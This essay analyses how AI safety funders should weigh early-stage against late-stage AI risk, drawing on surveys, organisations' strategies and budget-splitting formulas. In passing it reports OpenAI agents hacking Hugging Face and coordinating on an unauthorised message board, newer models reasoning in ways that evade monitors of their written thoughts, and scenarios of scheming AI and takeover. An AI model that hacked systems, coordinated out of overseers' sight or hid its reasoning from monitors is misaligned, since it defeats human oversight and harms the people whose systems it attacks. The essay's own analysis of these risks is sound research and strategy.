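Differences in who stays in a field can shift its majority view even if nobody changes their mind or reasons badly. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between the early-risk and late-risk views. If 80% of the first group stay, because experiments give them results, and only 40% of the second group stay, the field ends up with 40 people who hold the early-risk view and 20 who hold the late-risk view. A funder who polls them will find a two-thirds majority for the early-risk view.

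Wentworth also thinks individual researchers flinch from hard problems. In his account, they glimpse the hard part, see no way to begin, turn by reflex to something easier and only then find a justification. One justification he lists is that the easier work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. But Carlsmith and Leike argue for that plan in detail, and an explanation of researchers' motives doesn't answer their arguments. Wentworth's explanation is also almost impossible to test, because he says people who flinch can always find another justification, so any defence can count as more flinching.

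Employers can also select beliefs. In another of his examples, the chief executive of an AI company wants to win the race but needs a safety strategy. The executive has two advisers, both of whom may be sincere. One thinks alignment is incompatible with racing, while the other's views can be stretched, just barely, to allow it. The executive adopts the second adviser's views, and the version that spreads through the company favors racing even more.

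Experiments can mislead anyone who counts only the worrying results. Suppose each worrying result raises someone's estimate of early-stage risk by half, and each reassuring one leaves it unchanged. If five of ten experiments were worrying, the estimate would rise from 10% to 76%. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, since a company can treat every test its model passes as reassuring and explain away the failures. Ease of study can therefore also make the early stage look safer than it is. The late stage has no such experiments, which should make people less certain about its risk but is no reason to worry less.

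Some dangers are also easier to imagine than others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks, acknowledges that a severe outcome may be easier to picture for a security failure than for a gradual social change. This could raise or lower estimates of the risk from superintelligence, because the extinction it might cause is easy to picture but the steps leading there are not.

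### The same error from the other side

Theorists and campaigners have the opposite temptation, which is to believe that the late stage is very dangerous and that experiments on existing models will not make it safe. A theorem meant to hold for any mind, or a treaty against superintelligence, is most valuable if both beliefs are true. A theorist who stopped holding them might have to abandon years of work.

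Wentworth is a theorist himself, and his remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist into a community mostly separate from the present field. One reviewer read most of the essay as a complaint that the average alignment researcher doesn't share Wentworth's taste. A separate community might protect hard problems from neglect, but its members would also hear fewer objections. A researcher whom MIRI had supported commented on the essay that MIRI suffered to some degree from being an echo chamber and from its founders' lasting influence.

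The same commenter says extreme pessimism can push other people the opposite way. They may think that if MIRI is right, everyone is doomed anyway, so they might as well assume MIRI is wrong. This can be a sensible way to choose a project, since work only helps in futures where success is possible. It becomes tractability bias when someone treats the assumption as a forecast, such as when a researcher tells a legislator that superintelligence will probably be manageable.

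People can like theory without exaggerating its importance. In the discussion of *What just happened?* (2026), an early contributor to agent foundations describes the work as an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but doubts that it has much connection to aligning the AI that companies are now building.

Cotton-Barratt noted in 2015 that bias could favour either side, though he was comparing AI that arrives soon with AI that arrives later. People prefer problems that are close and concrete, which favours preparing for early arrival. They also hate looking silly, which discourages it, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely event will probably look silly afterwards. He thought the second effect was probably stronger, so people were doing too little about early arrival. Now that near-human systems are in use, preparing for them no longer looks silly,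 so his reason for expecting the early stage to be neglected mostly no longer applies.

### What surveys and experiments can show

There is little evidence that either bias has distorted estimates of AI risk. None of the surveys below collected separate estimates of early-stage and late-stage risk. At best, they show whether people's beliefs about AI risk in general vary with their work.

The most useful one is Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely it was to be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. He published the 44 anonymous replies, and the medians below are calculated from them.

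| Respondents | Number | Too little technical safety research | AI not doing what its deployers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reported only technical safety research | 26 | 22.5% | 35% |
| People who reported only governance or strategy research | 10 | 12% | 16.5% |
| People who named MIRI as their employer | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| People who named OpenAI as their employer | 6 | 12.5% | 26% |

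On the second question, the lowest answer from MIRI was 66% and the highest from OpenAI was 30%. MIRI was known for theory about superintelligence, while OpenAI was building AI systems, so people's work may have shaped their beliefs. But people may also have joined the organisation they already agreed with. The groups are tiny, and Bensinger warns that people's views may have affected whether they replied.

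Social pressure may also distort answers. A commenter on the survey recalls feeling uneasy about answering 65% in a similar survey in 2020, because respected colleagues would probably say 10%. The commenter answered honestly anyway, but others may not have.

Broader surveys also show differences between professions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. This may be because learning the arguments made people more worried, or because people who were already worried sought them out. Only about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, and most of those came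 through a single fellowship.

An older survey, described in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, found a similar pattern. Experts in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those doing ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

A better test would follow the same people over time. The closest is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which covered 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. Of these, 69% said they now thought the scenario most associated with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* less likely than in their first year in the field. Experience with real systems may have improved their judgement, or they may have drifted towards dangers they could work on. Clarke and colleagues also suggest that people may now expect some other catastrophe to happen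 first. They did not report whether anyone had changed research area, so the survey can't show whether people changed their work before or after they changed their minds.

At MIRI, tractability seems to have affected the work but not the risk estimate. MIRI largely gave up on solving alignment through theory and turned to policy, but its staff still regard superintelligence as extremely dangerous. People should respond this way when work proves intractable, though one organisation is little evidence of how often they do.

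Psychologists have stronger evidence about a related bias. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) found that Republicans doubted environmental science partly because they disliked the usual proposed remedies. In another study, people with liberal views on gun control showed the same kind of motivated doubt about crime. Duke Today (2014) quotes Campbell as saying that a proposed solution logically should not influence belief in the problem, but it does. These experiments tested how ordinary people respond to solutions they dislike, not how specialists respond to difficult ones. They apply most directly to the dispute over a halt. An engineer who hates the idea of a ban may doubt the late-stage danger for that reason, and a campaigner who wants companies restrained may believe in it too readily.

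Specialists in different fields also disagree about the risks of other technologies. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Different knowledge, different values or loyalty to a field could explain this difference, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee that a risk estimate is independent of the expert's work.

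AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally don't think current research is on track to solve alignment, or that it covers the plausible approaches well. This counts against the simplest form of the bias charge, because evidently not all researchers have persuaded themselves that the work they can do is enough. Accusations of bias settle very little in any case, because both sides can make them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records speakers who blame complacency about AI on denial, and one who blames fear of AI on male status anxiety.

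### When neglecting a large risk is right

Another reviewer of Wentworth's essay replies that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is correct prioritisation by tractability. The defence is strong, as an example shows. Suppose 10% of the remaining risk is at the early stage and 90% at the late stage, but late work is only a twentieth as tractable. The split rule then gives 69% of the money to early work. A foundation that spends most of its budget on near-human models may therefore believe that most of the risk comes later and be acting correctly on that belief, so a budget alone isn't enough to identify tractability bias.

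Experts can judge importance separately from tractability when asked about each. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 specialists rate areas of technical research on both, each out of 5. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Preventing models from copying themselves out of a company scored 4.00 and 2.75. Only four people rated each of these areas, but Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* likewise reports that many of the most important priorities in AI security are among the hardest. Access control and the prevention of self-copying both address dangers that near-human systems could pose, so work on early transformative AI isn't always easy.

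The defence has two limits. First, O'Brien and colleagues defined tractability as measurable progress from about $10 million over two years, and acknowledge that this disadvantages research that needs longer or costs more. A funder who uses such a rating to judge a twenty-year programme may reject it because it is slow rather than hopeless. Second, tractability is a property of individual projects, not of a whole stage. Someone who decides that theoretical work on superintelligence is hopeless has a reason to stop funding it, but should still compare work on early transformative AI with slowing development, which also addresses the risk from superintelligence.

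### Checks a funder can run

The easiest check is to have advisers estimate early-stage and late-stage risk before anyone discusses projects or they see any applications. Each adviser can write down both estimates anonymously, with a range for each. The funder then asks about tractability separately, preferably asking different people. Anyone who later wants to change a risk estimate should have to name the evidence for the change, and finding a good project doesn't count as evidence about risk.

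MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a useful format for these questions. Experts judged each risk twice, first assuming that governments and organisations carry on as usual, then assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The first answer estimates the size of the danger, and the difference between the two answers gives a separate, rough measure of tractability.

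A second check is to imagine that tractability were reversed. Suppose researchers could run cheap, safe experiments on superintelligence but could not study near-human systems, so that late work was three times as tractable as early work. With an early risk of 10% and a late risk of 50%, the early share of the budget should fall from 37.5% to about 6%. The risk estimates should stay the same unless the adviser can explain the change, for example by saying that other people would now fix the late-stage problems. If the adviser finds superintelligence more frightening just because it has become easier to study, tractability is biasing the risk estimate. Theorists and campaigners should try the same exercise, imagining that their own work had become useless and asking whether superintelligence would still seem as dangerous.

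Before paying for an experiment, a funder can ask the researchers what result would lower their estimate of the risk, and by how much. If no result would lower it, the researchers are not treating the experiment as a test of that estimate.

Choosing advisers needs care too. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite evidence from sociology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They also advise scepticism towards assessors with political or financial stakes. A funder could ask each adviser which grants, jobs or campaigns would lose support if the other stage proved more dangerous, then look for someone with the opposite stake. If an experimenter and a theorist both think a risk is large, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two experimenters.

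Finally, funders could collect the missing evidence by asking the people they support to fill in a short form every year. It could record both risk estimates, the person's current research area and any planned change of work. After several years, it would show whether people tend to change their estimates before or after they change fields. The form should also go to people who have left the field, because otherwise Alice would drop out of the data while Bob remained.

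## Reading safety organisations' strategies as bets

The value of a grant depends on what others already fund, so a funder needs to know which stage of danger other organisations are preparing for. Few of them publish separate estimates of early-stage and late-stage risk. But an organisation that puts most of its effort into one kind of work is betting that this work will matter, and an outsider can ask what would have to be true for the bet to succeed.

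Four questions help:

1. What does the organisation say about when AI becomes dangerous, and is this its official view or that of one employee?
2. Where do its staff and money go? Recent changes are more informative than totals, because many of the staff may have joined under an older strategy.
3. What would it regret if it turned out to be wrong? If superintelligence proved easy to align, for example, a campaign to ban it would look like a costly mistake.
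4. What else could explain its choices? It may be doing what its staff are good at, what helps it sell products or what its funders will pay for.

Answering the fourth question often weakens the conclusion a great deal. Suppose an outsider thinks an organisation is equally likely to hold the early-risk view or the late-risk view, then learns that it spends nearly everything on experiments with existing models. If 80% of organisations with the early-risk view would do this, and 60% of those with the late-risk view would do it because their staff know how to run experiments, the probability of the early-risk view rises only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose the organisation also turns down a large contract to protect that work. If, among organisations that spend this way, 20% of those with the early-risk view would turn it down but only 4% of those with the late-risk view would, the probability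 rises to 87%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a costly choice is usually better evidence than an ordinary budget.

How much a company spends on safety can also be misleading. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company could truthfully report spending 1,000 hours evaluating a model even if it had ignored the results. He wants outsiders to judge companies by whether a measure improves safety rather than by how much the company sacrificed for it.

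The table applies these questions to six organisations. Its last column is inference, and none of the six has described its strategy in exactly these words. Only MIRI's row draws on a published budget, while the other rows list each organisation's most visible safety work.

| Organisation | Stated view | Main spending or visible work | Implied bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone | communications and policy | governments will agree to a halt before anyone builds it |
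| Redwood Research | powerful AI may deliberately act against its developers | AI control, tests for deception, advice to companies | stopping early schemers leaves people time to find a lasting solution |
| Google DeepMind's safety team | catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely (Shah's own view) | problems expected within about five years | warning signs will appear early enough to act on |
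| Anthropic | nobody knows how hard alignment will be | training, testing and monitoring its own models | a careful leading developer can solve the problem |
| OpenAI | people will need AI's help to align superintelligence | automated AI research | AI researchers will become trustworthy soon enough |
| UK AI Security Institute | automated alignment research could mislead people (a staff paper) | testing models and funding outside research | people outside the companies can find what the companies miss |

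### MIRI's bet on governments

MIRI's strategy is the easiest of the six to read as a bet. MIRI mainly did technical research from 2000 until about 2022, before turning to campaigning for a halt. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) gives two reasons for the change. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and the release of ChatGPT had made governments more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same reasons. Both are necessary, because pessimism about alignment alone would not make a campaign for a halt worthwhile.

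MIRI's budget matches its stated view. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, and its median projection for 2026 was about $8 million. The 2026 projection included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Most of the governance work is counted as research, and MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research. Its main policy proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and its governance team published six more papers in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

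Funding does not explain MIRI's 2023 change of strategy well. Two years later, MIRI still did not know how many of its past supporters would pay for communications and policy. Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, well short of the $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These gifts came too late to have caused the 2023 change, though they could make a future one harder.

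Comparative advantage doesn't explain it either. In 2023 MIRI was a research group, and a supporter who welcomed the announcement wondered whether staff recruited for technical work could adapt to policy. MIRI gave up work it knew how to do because it had stopped believing the work would succeed in time. That is unusually good evidence that MIRI sincerely holds its late-risk view, but it isn't evidence that the view is correct.

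MIRI's bet could go wrong in two main ways. If alignment proved manageable, a successful campaign would have needlessly delayed the benefits of superintelligence. If governments refused to act, MIRI would have little technical work to fall back on. Another commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

The bet also depends on a very long halt. According to a footnote that a third commenter quoted, MIRI's leading figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, think people should not try to align superintelligence at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example through whole brain emulation, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. A treaty that collapsed after five years would probably not allow enough time for this.

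### Redwood's bet on surviving the first schemers

Redwood Research's work seems to directly reflect the early-risk view. It says it studies the risk that powerful AI systems purposefully act against their developers and human institutions. It develops AI control, demonstrates strategic deception in existing models and advises governments and companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In August 2026, it and METR published an investigation into a group of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

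But Greenblatt has doubts about what comes after the early stage. In an online exchange about automating safety research, he described two acceptable end points. One is a successful handover to trustworthy AI systems. The other is an agreement not to build uncontrollable AI for more than ten years, which would give people time to work out something else. He thinks the research needed for a handover is hard and that "our best ideas aren't amazing". He is less worried about getting AI to help, and expects people could get a good deal of help even from scheming AIs.

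He described Redwood as probably more sceptical of automated safety research than AI companies are, but less sceptical than most people in the online community he was writing in. This suggests that Redwood focuses on early systems to prevent an early catastrophe and keep options open, without being confident about which option will work. The focus doesn't mean it expects the late stage to be safe. Redwood has also argued for improving AI's conceptual reasoning, which would make little sense if it thought scheming was the only serious obstacle.

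Redwood's choices are consistent with comparative advantage. Redwood introduced the field of AI control, so it would probably continue that work even if its staff came to think the late stage was somewhat more dangerous. If the late-risk view is correct, Redwood would regret having helped companies keep using AI safely until they built something nobody could control.

Redwood and MIRI disagree partly about how much it would help if AI progressed gradually to superintelligence. In a discussion of MIRI's case, a critic said that three years with near-human systems before superintelligence would make a takeover look about a third as likely. A defender of MIRI's position argued that, however slowly AI improves, safety methods must still carry over to the first systems able to take over. In the defender's example, if 24 things change along the way, and people notice 12 early and foresee another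 six, the remaining six could still kill them.

Shlegeris replied that a change of situation isn't enough to show that safety methods will fail, because the new situation may be similar in the ways that matter. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. The defender is right that slow progress cannot remove the danger, but as Shlegeris points out, the argument doesn't establish how likely failure is. Estimating that requires naming the changes and explaining why they would break a particular method.

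### Google DeepMind's five-year horizon

Shah speaks for himself, not for Google, and his team only advises the company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule the team's advice about a model. Shah's account is therefore good evidence of the safety team's bet but weaker evidence of the company's.

Shah says the team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. It forecasts roughly what coming models will be able to do, works out what dangers could result and tries to have safeguards ready. If it were not ready, the options would include slowing down, pausing or going to governments. The team does not try to solve every problem of superintelligence in advance, and Shah thinks it would be "sheer hubris" for anyone to claim to have foreseen them all.

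In 2026 he objected online to the common claim that every AI company's safety plan is to have AI do its alignment homework. He compared using AI help to hiring. A team hires people because it has a lot of work to do, and it takes precautions against bad hires, but nobody would call hiring its safety plan.

A critic asked Shah whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence, and pointed out that Google DeepMind's long paper on its approach to safety leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. Shah answered that he didn't think it made sense to have a plan in the critic's sense. To the extent he has one, it is to forecast capabilities and risks some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. As he remembered it, the passage about new risks referred to dangers other than misalignment. He also thinks the paper's defences against misalignment, especially its methods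 for training aligned models, could extend to superintelligence.

The critic was not reassured, and argued that large projects such as the Apollo programme had an early list of core problems and plausible solutions, even though many details changed later. If Google DeepMind had no such list for superintelligence, the critic said, Shah should tell its leaders so plainly. Shah replied that by this standard the paper already contained a plan.

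Shah and the critic were partly arguing about a word. Shah has a good case against a detailed plan for a system whose design nobody knows. But the critic's worry doesn't depend on such a plan, because planning a few years at a time is safe only if somebody can tell when that approach has stopped working. Shah's answer would be stronger if it listed the signs that would make his team recommend stopping.

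Kokotajlo extended the hiring comparison by imagining recruits who each come in 10,000 copies, think 50 times as fast as anyone else, and start working in the department that chooses future recruits. A few bad choices there could spread through the whole organisation. Shah replied that human organisations also drift from their original purpose, and that he would be much more optimistic if AI were only going to be that powerful.

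The team is implicitly betting that dangers will become visible while people can still respond. They would have less time to respond if AI sped up the research. If the pace doubled, the progress Shah now expects over five years would take two and a half. He has said he would look for a speed-up in an index that combines many benchmarks. METR has since found such a speed-up at Anthropic, though a smaller one when it included other developers. This gives his team a reason to shorten its planning cycle, and perhaps to bring forward work it had expected to have time for later.

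The horizon may also reflect what a safety team can achieve inside a company. Shah says a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly damage something else, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. A team in that position would probably focus on the next few models even if it were very worried about superintelligence.

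### Two interpretability teams change course

Changes of direction are especially useful for this kind of inference, and two similar teams have made nearly the same change. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had, over the previous year, largely moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

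This looks like a bet that the danger is close, and some of Lindsey's reasons support that reading. Developers need interpretability to investigate misconduct that has already happened, such as attacks on real computer systems. They may also be losing the ability to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Shah had guessed that such monitoring would remain useful for about four or five more years. These findings are a reason to prepare for it to stop being useful sooner, though they do not refute his guess.

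The team could also have made this change because the old approach was too slow, whatever it thought about when the danger would come. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better and already supports some of Anthropic's monitors.

Google DeepMind's experience favours that explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published a year earlier, describes how the company's interpretability team also gave up ambitious reverse-engineering. It says the team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, suit its skills and let it measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites a case from Anthropic in which adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

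Shah, who works at the same company, doubts that an intelligence explosion is imminent. If two teams made the same move at companies where leading people expect different timelines, a likely cause is that both were disappointed with the old method. This inference is tentative because the interpretability team may not share Shah's forecast. Whatever the cause, two of the best-equipped teams have reduced their work on fully explaining neural networks, so for funders, an outside group that still has a promising approach is now more neglected.

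### Anthropic's bet on itself

Anthropic describes its strategy as a portfolio. In a 2023 statement, it set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are more or less enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, safety is achievable but takes a lot of scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world so that institutions could prevent anyone from building it.

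An organisation that describes its strategy as a portfolio may still be betting mostly on some scenarios. Anthropic's *Alignment* page divides the team's work into training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and evaluating and overseeing it. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts on alignment, 39 from the team that tests models for dangerous abilities and 35 on interpretability, which together were just over half of its 232 posts. Posts are a poor measure of staff or money, but nearly all of this work helps most in the optimistic and intermediate scenarios. It helps in the pessimistic one mainly if it produces evidence strong enough to persuade Anthropic and others to stop.

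Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reads the bet similarly. He thinks Anthropic is a great company to have if the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder. Anthropic would answer that a safety-minded developer at the frontier can study the most capable models and influence its rivals, which it could not do from outside.

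Commercial pressure explains many of the same choices. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't cheat, so much alignment work would be worth paying for even if nobody feared extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October share filing that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to rivals without it. He adds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. Companies write filings for investors to satisfy securities law, so the brevity is weak evidence about what Anthropic's leaders believe. The business plan is stronger evidence, because it commits the company to the step that people with the early-risk view fear most.

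Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. A month later Amodei announced the delay to the company's next training run. A purely commercial company would have been less likely to do that, so the delay is some evidence of sincere concern, but it is far too small to suggest that Anthropic has moved to the pessimistic scenario.

### Disagreement about automated researchers

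OpenAI made its bet unusually explicit in July 2023, when it formed a Superalignment team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

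OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal still involves automating research, but it is broader than the team's, since an AI researcher can improve capabilities as easily as safety.

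OpenAI still seems to be betting on automated research, but it has become much harder to see whether it still reserves resources for alignment. The team's dissolution doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders stopped worrying about superintelligence. They may have wanted to spread safety work across the company, or the departures may have left the team unable to continue. But commercial pressure fits Leike's account better than a change of mind about risk does. If automated researchers produce convincing but mistaken safety work, OpenAI would regret not keeping a strong, separate group of people to check it.

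Shah expects automation too but sees little reason to prepare for it now. He thinks most alignment research will look much like capabilities research, so an AI system that speeds up one should speed up the other if the company gives it enough computing power. He is more worried that governments will fall behind, and says speeding up governance is one of the two things he would do if he had to change careers. Anthropic has done more to test the idea, including running experiments in 2026 with agents that do alignment research.

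The UK AI Security Institute has published the most detailed criticism of these hopes, in Bowkis and colleagues' paper on hard-to-supervise tasks. It also funds alternatives through the Alignment Project, which it and its partners began in 2025 with £15 million for research in areas ranging from complexity theory and cognitive science to AI control. This range suggests that the Institute doesn't expect current methods to be enough and doesn't know which alternative will work.

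The Institute's position explains part of this. It has no leading model to turn into thousands of researchers, but it has public money and access to the companies' models, so it is best placed to fund outsiders and test models. It also risks less by criticising automation than a company whose business depends on automation would. If AI soon became both cheap and trustworthy at alignment research, the Institute would regret some of its grants. If it did not, those grants might have supported some of the few approaches left. This makes the Institute's strategy the most hedged of the six.

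### How the field divides its people and money

Stephen McAleese's 2025 count of the field found about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as governance. His figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100, so the non-technical workforce had grown five-fold while the technical workforce had doubled. These totals don't separate experiments from theory, but the small size of the theory groups suggests that most technical workers do experiments.

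Money is harder to compare, because companies do not usually publish how much they spend on safety, and their budgets are far larger than the nonprofits'. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026. A thousandth of that, spent on theory, would be about 16 times MIRI's 2026 budget. A decision by one company could therefore make a neglected area crowded, so a funder should ask the companies about their plans before relying on a count of nonprofits.

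It would also help to ask each organisation what would make it change its bet. MIRI, for example, named one belief about research and another about governments, and moved its staff when both had changed. If an organisation can name such beliefs in advance, a funder can check every year whether it still holds them, and other funders get some warning that a kind of work may soon lose its main supporter.

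## Dividing a budget when the peak of risk is uncertain

An organisation can base its whole strategy on one view of when risk will peak, but a funder who finds both the early-risk and late-risk views plausible has to set a budget before anyone knows which is right.

Averaging the two views' risk estimates and applying the split rule to the averages can produce a badly wrong split, because the same improvement in the odds of surviving one stage is worth more if humanity is likely to survive the other.

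### Averaging the value of the money

On any single view, a small rise in the log-odds of surviving stage i raises S, the chance of surviving both stages, by S(1 − sᵢ) times that rise. Someone unsure between views should average this quantity across them, weighting each view by its probability. If E stands for that average, the best split is

x₁ : x₂ = t₁ × E[S(1 − s₁)] : t₂ × E[S(1 − s₂)]

With only one view, S cancels and the formula reduces to the earlier rule. Suppose a funder considers the two views equally likely and thinks work on the two stages is equally tractable. The risks below are illustrative.

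| | Early-risk view | Late-risk view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage risk | 25% | 5% | |
| Late-stage risk | 10% | 80% | |
| Chance of surviving both (S) | 67.5% | 19% | |
| Value of early work, S(1 − s₁) | 0.169 | 0.010 | 0.089 |
| Value of late work, S(1 − s₂) | 0.068 | 0.152 | 0.110 |

The early share is 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.110), or about 45%. It would be 71% under the early-risk view alone and 6% under the late-risk view alone. Averaging the risks first gives only 25%. A funder who gives the early-risk view a 75% chance of being right should put 59% into early work, and one who gives it a 25% chance should put in 27%.

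If the late-risk view puts late-stage risk at 99% instead of 80%, the early share rises to about 69%. On that view, humanity then has less than a 1% chance of surviving both stages, and even doubling that chance would leave it below 2%. Spending therefore helps mainly if the early-risk view is right.

That result depends on the assumption that money multiplies the odds of survival. A halt to development might instead remove a large part of late-stage risk outright. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of achieving a lasting halt that would halve this risk. On the late-risk view, the campaign adds 0.38 percentage points to S if the late-stage risk is 80% and 0.47 points if it is 99%. Averaged over both views, this increase in risk makes the campaign about a fifth more valuable, while research on aligning superintelligence loses about two thirds of its value.

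A very pessimistic funder therefore has reason to support a halt and early-stage work, and to give rather little to theory. MIRI's move from theory to policy is consistent with supporting a halt. The case for campaigning for one is weaker if the halt would probably collapse, or if governments are least likely to agree to it in the scenarios where it is most needed.

### Other ways to hedge

A funder who distrusts the averaging can use a simpler method. Different methods give these early shares for the same two views.

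| Method | Late-stage risk of 80% on the late-risk view | Late-stage risk of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the value of the money | 45% | 69% |
| Give each view half the money to divide as it likes | 39% | 38% |
| Minimise the worst regret | 40% | 60% |
| Average the risks first | 25% | 22% |

Giving each view a fixed share avoids having to compare the views. If the whole world did this with the 80% figure, it would lose the equivalent of less than 1% of its safety budget compared with the best split. With the 99% figure, it would lose the equivalent of about a sixth of that budget.

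Some funders already divide money in this way. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* describes how this large philanthropic funder spreads resources across several worldviews, or sets of moral and empirical assumptions, because it finds more than one plausible. For example, it must decide how much to spend on reducing animal suffering rather than helping people, and the two are hard to compare in a common unit. Under both the early-risk and late-risk views, the goal is human survival, so a funder can compare them directly and has less need for fixed shares.

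*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) adds that if the two sides negotiate over the money, the result will depend on things like their skill and stubbornness. A funder would very possibly do better by deciding how much it values each outcome.

*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows that if returns don't diminish, a funder should give everything to the cause that is best in expectation, however unsure the funder is about which cause will turn out best. Coefficient Giving accepts much of this reasoning, but says it has enough money to transform several fields and would face rapidly diminishing returns in any one of them. A small foundation usually has too little money to change the returns in either field much, so uncertainty alone gives it little reason to split its budget.

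A funder can minimise the worst regret without assigning probabilities to the views. For each possible split, the funder works out how much worse it would be, on each view, than the split that view considers best, then chooses the split whose largest loss is smallest. This suits someone who can't say whether the early-risk view has a 30% or a 70% chance of being right. But the answer depends on which views the funder includes, so one extreme view can change the budget even if hardly anyone believes it.

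Climate planners use a related approach. Gambhir and Lempert recommend identifying which shocks, such as a pandemic or an energy crisis, would disrupt a plan, then making the plan less vulnerable to them. A safety funder could do the same for a grant. For example, a plan that depends on one company keeping its lead needs to account for the company losing it.

If organisations specialise, the field as a whole can hedge without each organisation having to. Cotton-Barratt suggested this for early and late arrival of AI, preferring separate efforts to one strategy that tries to handle both. He also thought a high-leverage opportunity on either problem was often better than a typical one on the other, so a funder with rare expertise should generally use that expertise. But funders may all respond to the same gap. If three foundations each see that theory is $30 million short and each fills the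 gap, theory gets $60 million too much. They can avoid this by sharing their plans before committing.

### Holding money back

A funder can also spend in stages and rebalance as evidence arrives. In the 80% example, learning which view was right before spending anything would do about as much good as having 27% more money. Waiting to find out would be worthwhile only if the delay reduced what the money could achieve by less than about a fifth. Real evidence will be much less conclusive, so it justifies a much smaller loss.

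The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. It lists the FTX Foundation, which has since collapsed, among the main funders, so its figures are out of date. Its conclusion looks stronger now that AI does a growing share of AI research, because there is less time left to use saved money.

A funder should write down in advance what would trigger spending from any reserve. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests agreeing on a marker for the start of very rapid AI-driven progress, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. But outsiders couldn't measure that share well, so the funder should choose triggers it can observe, and specify how much money each one would move and where.

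### What cannot wait

The reserve should come mostly from money meant for late-stage risk. Cotton-Barratt argued that work on early systems should continue because nobody can address early-stage risk later. Forethought similarly argues that only people living now can work on the first transformation, while people who live after it can work on later ones.

This argument depends on later people having time to act. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which companies race and superintelligence arrives about a year after AI automates coding. In that scenario, people who waited for the second stage before starting work on it would barely have time to hire.

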